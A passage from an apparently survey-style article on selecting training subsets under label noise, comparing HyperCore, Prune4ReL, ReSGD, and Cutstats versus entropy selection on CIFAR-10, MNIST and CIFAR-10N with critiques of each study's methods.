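| 30% | 85.9 | 91.1 | 41.2% |
| 40% | 83.7 | 86.9 | 50.5% |

The improvement over the full data was largest at 20% noise and smaller at 40%. Between 10% and 40% noise, HyperCore removed more images than were mislabelled, so it discarded correctly labelled images making up at least 6% to 11% of the dataset.

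This robustness comes with weaker results when labels are clean. Moser and colleagues write that HyperCore gave the best results on clean CIFAR-10 for subsets between 0.1% and 10%, but in their own figures random selection did better at 5% (64.5% against 60.3%) and at 10% (75.7% against 71.1%).

They also tested coverage-centric coreset selection, which discards the hardest examples and then samples evenly across levels of difficulty. Discarding the hardest examples should remove many wrong labels, but they ran this method only on clean labels, so the comparison doesn't show how well such stratified sampling handles label errors. With a 10% subset, the method reached 73.1%, better than HyperCore but worse than random selection.

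*Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy* (2023) introduces Prune4ReL, in which a selected example contributes more to its neighbours' coverage the more confident a briefly trained classifier is about it. A concave function makes further contributions to the same neighbour count for less, much as in COM. An example with a doubtful label adds little coverage, so the greedy algorithm continues to pick from the area around it. The class-balanced version takes examples from each recorded class in turn, assuming that most labels are correct.

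### Learnable priors

In *Probabilistic Multi-Source Data Selection via Learnable Categorical Priors*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe ReSGD, an algorithm that learns a selection probability for every example. It repeatedly draws a subset, trains a model on it and adjusts the probabilities. It raises an example's probability if the example's loss is higher under the subset's model than under a reference model. This is the RHO-LOSS comparison, applied to subsets instead of training steps. When the pool consists of several sources, each source has its own budget.

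Cai and colleagues tested subsets of 200 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels wrong. Some errors were uniform, and others always changed the label to one neighbouring class. ReSGD had the highest accuracy and selected the fewest wrong labels. But they trained each method's final model with the settings from its original paper, so optimisers and numbers of training steps differed. Differences in accuracy may therefore reflect the training as well as the selection. The number of wrong labels selected is the more reliable comparison.

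In a harder test, 1,000 of 10,000 MNIST labels were corrupted, and the algorithm started with 90% of the selection probability on 200 of the mislabeled examples. Within 50 iterations, it moved almost all the probability to correctly labeled examples. The reference model was trained on 10,000 separate, correctly labeled images, so the test shows that the algorithm can recover from a bad start if it has a good reference.

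The standard version instead trains the reference model on the full noisy dataset. If that model memorises a wrong label, its loss on the example is close to zero, so the algorithm treats the mislabelled example as worth learning. Training must therefore stop before the reference model memorises errors. The paper's approximation guarantee also assumes that adding an example never makes the trained model worse, which is doubtful when labels are wrong.

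### Cleaner subsets and better models

Most of these methods try to select correctly labelled examples. *Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels* (2020) gives a theoretical reason for this: a network's error depends on how much label noise remains in its training set. The paper leaves to future work a formal proof that the selected subsets generalise better.

A subset with fewer label errors does not always train a better model. *Leveraging Data Symmetries to Select an Optimal Subset of Training Data* (2026) reports results on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, in which about 40% of the human labels are wrong.

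| Training data | Correct labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All images, noisy labels | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| Random subset | 60.0% | 58.8% |
| Cutstats | 77.3% | 51.4% |
| Entropy | 78.2% | 62.2% |

Cutstats selects examples whose labels agree with those of their neighbours, as the neighbour-based PMI score does. Its subset had far more correct labels than the random one, but training on it gave an accuracy seven points lower. The entropy-based subset was about as clean as the Cutstats subset and gave an accuracy 11 points higher. This is probably because neighbours agree most often on typical images, so the Cutstats subset lacked the unusual examples that a classifier needs.
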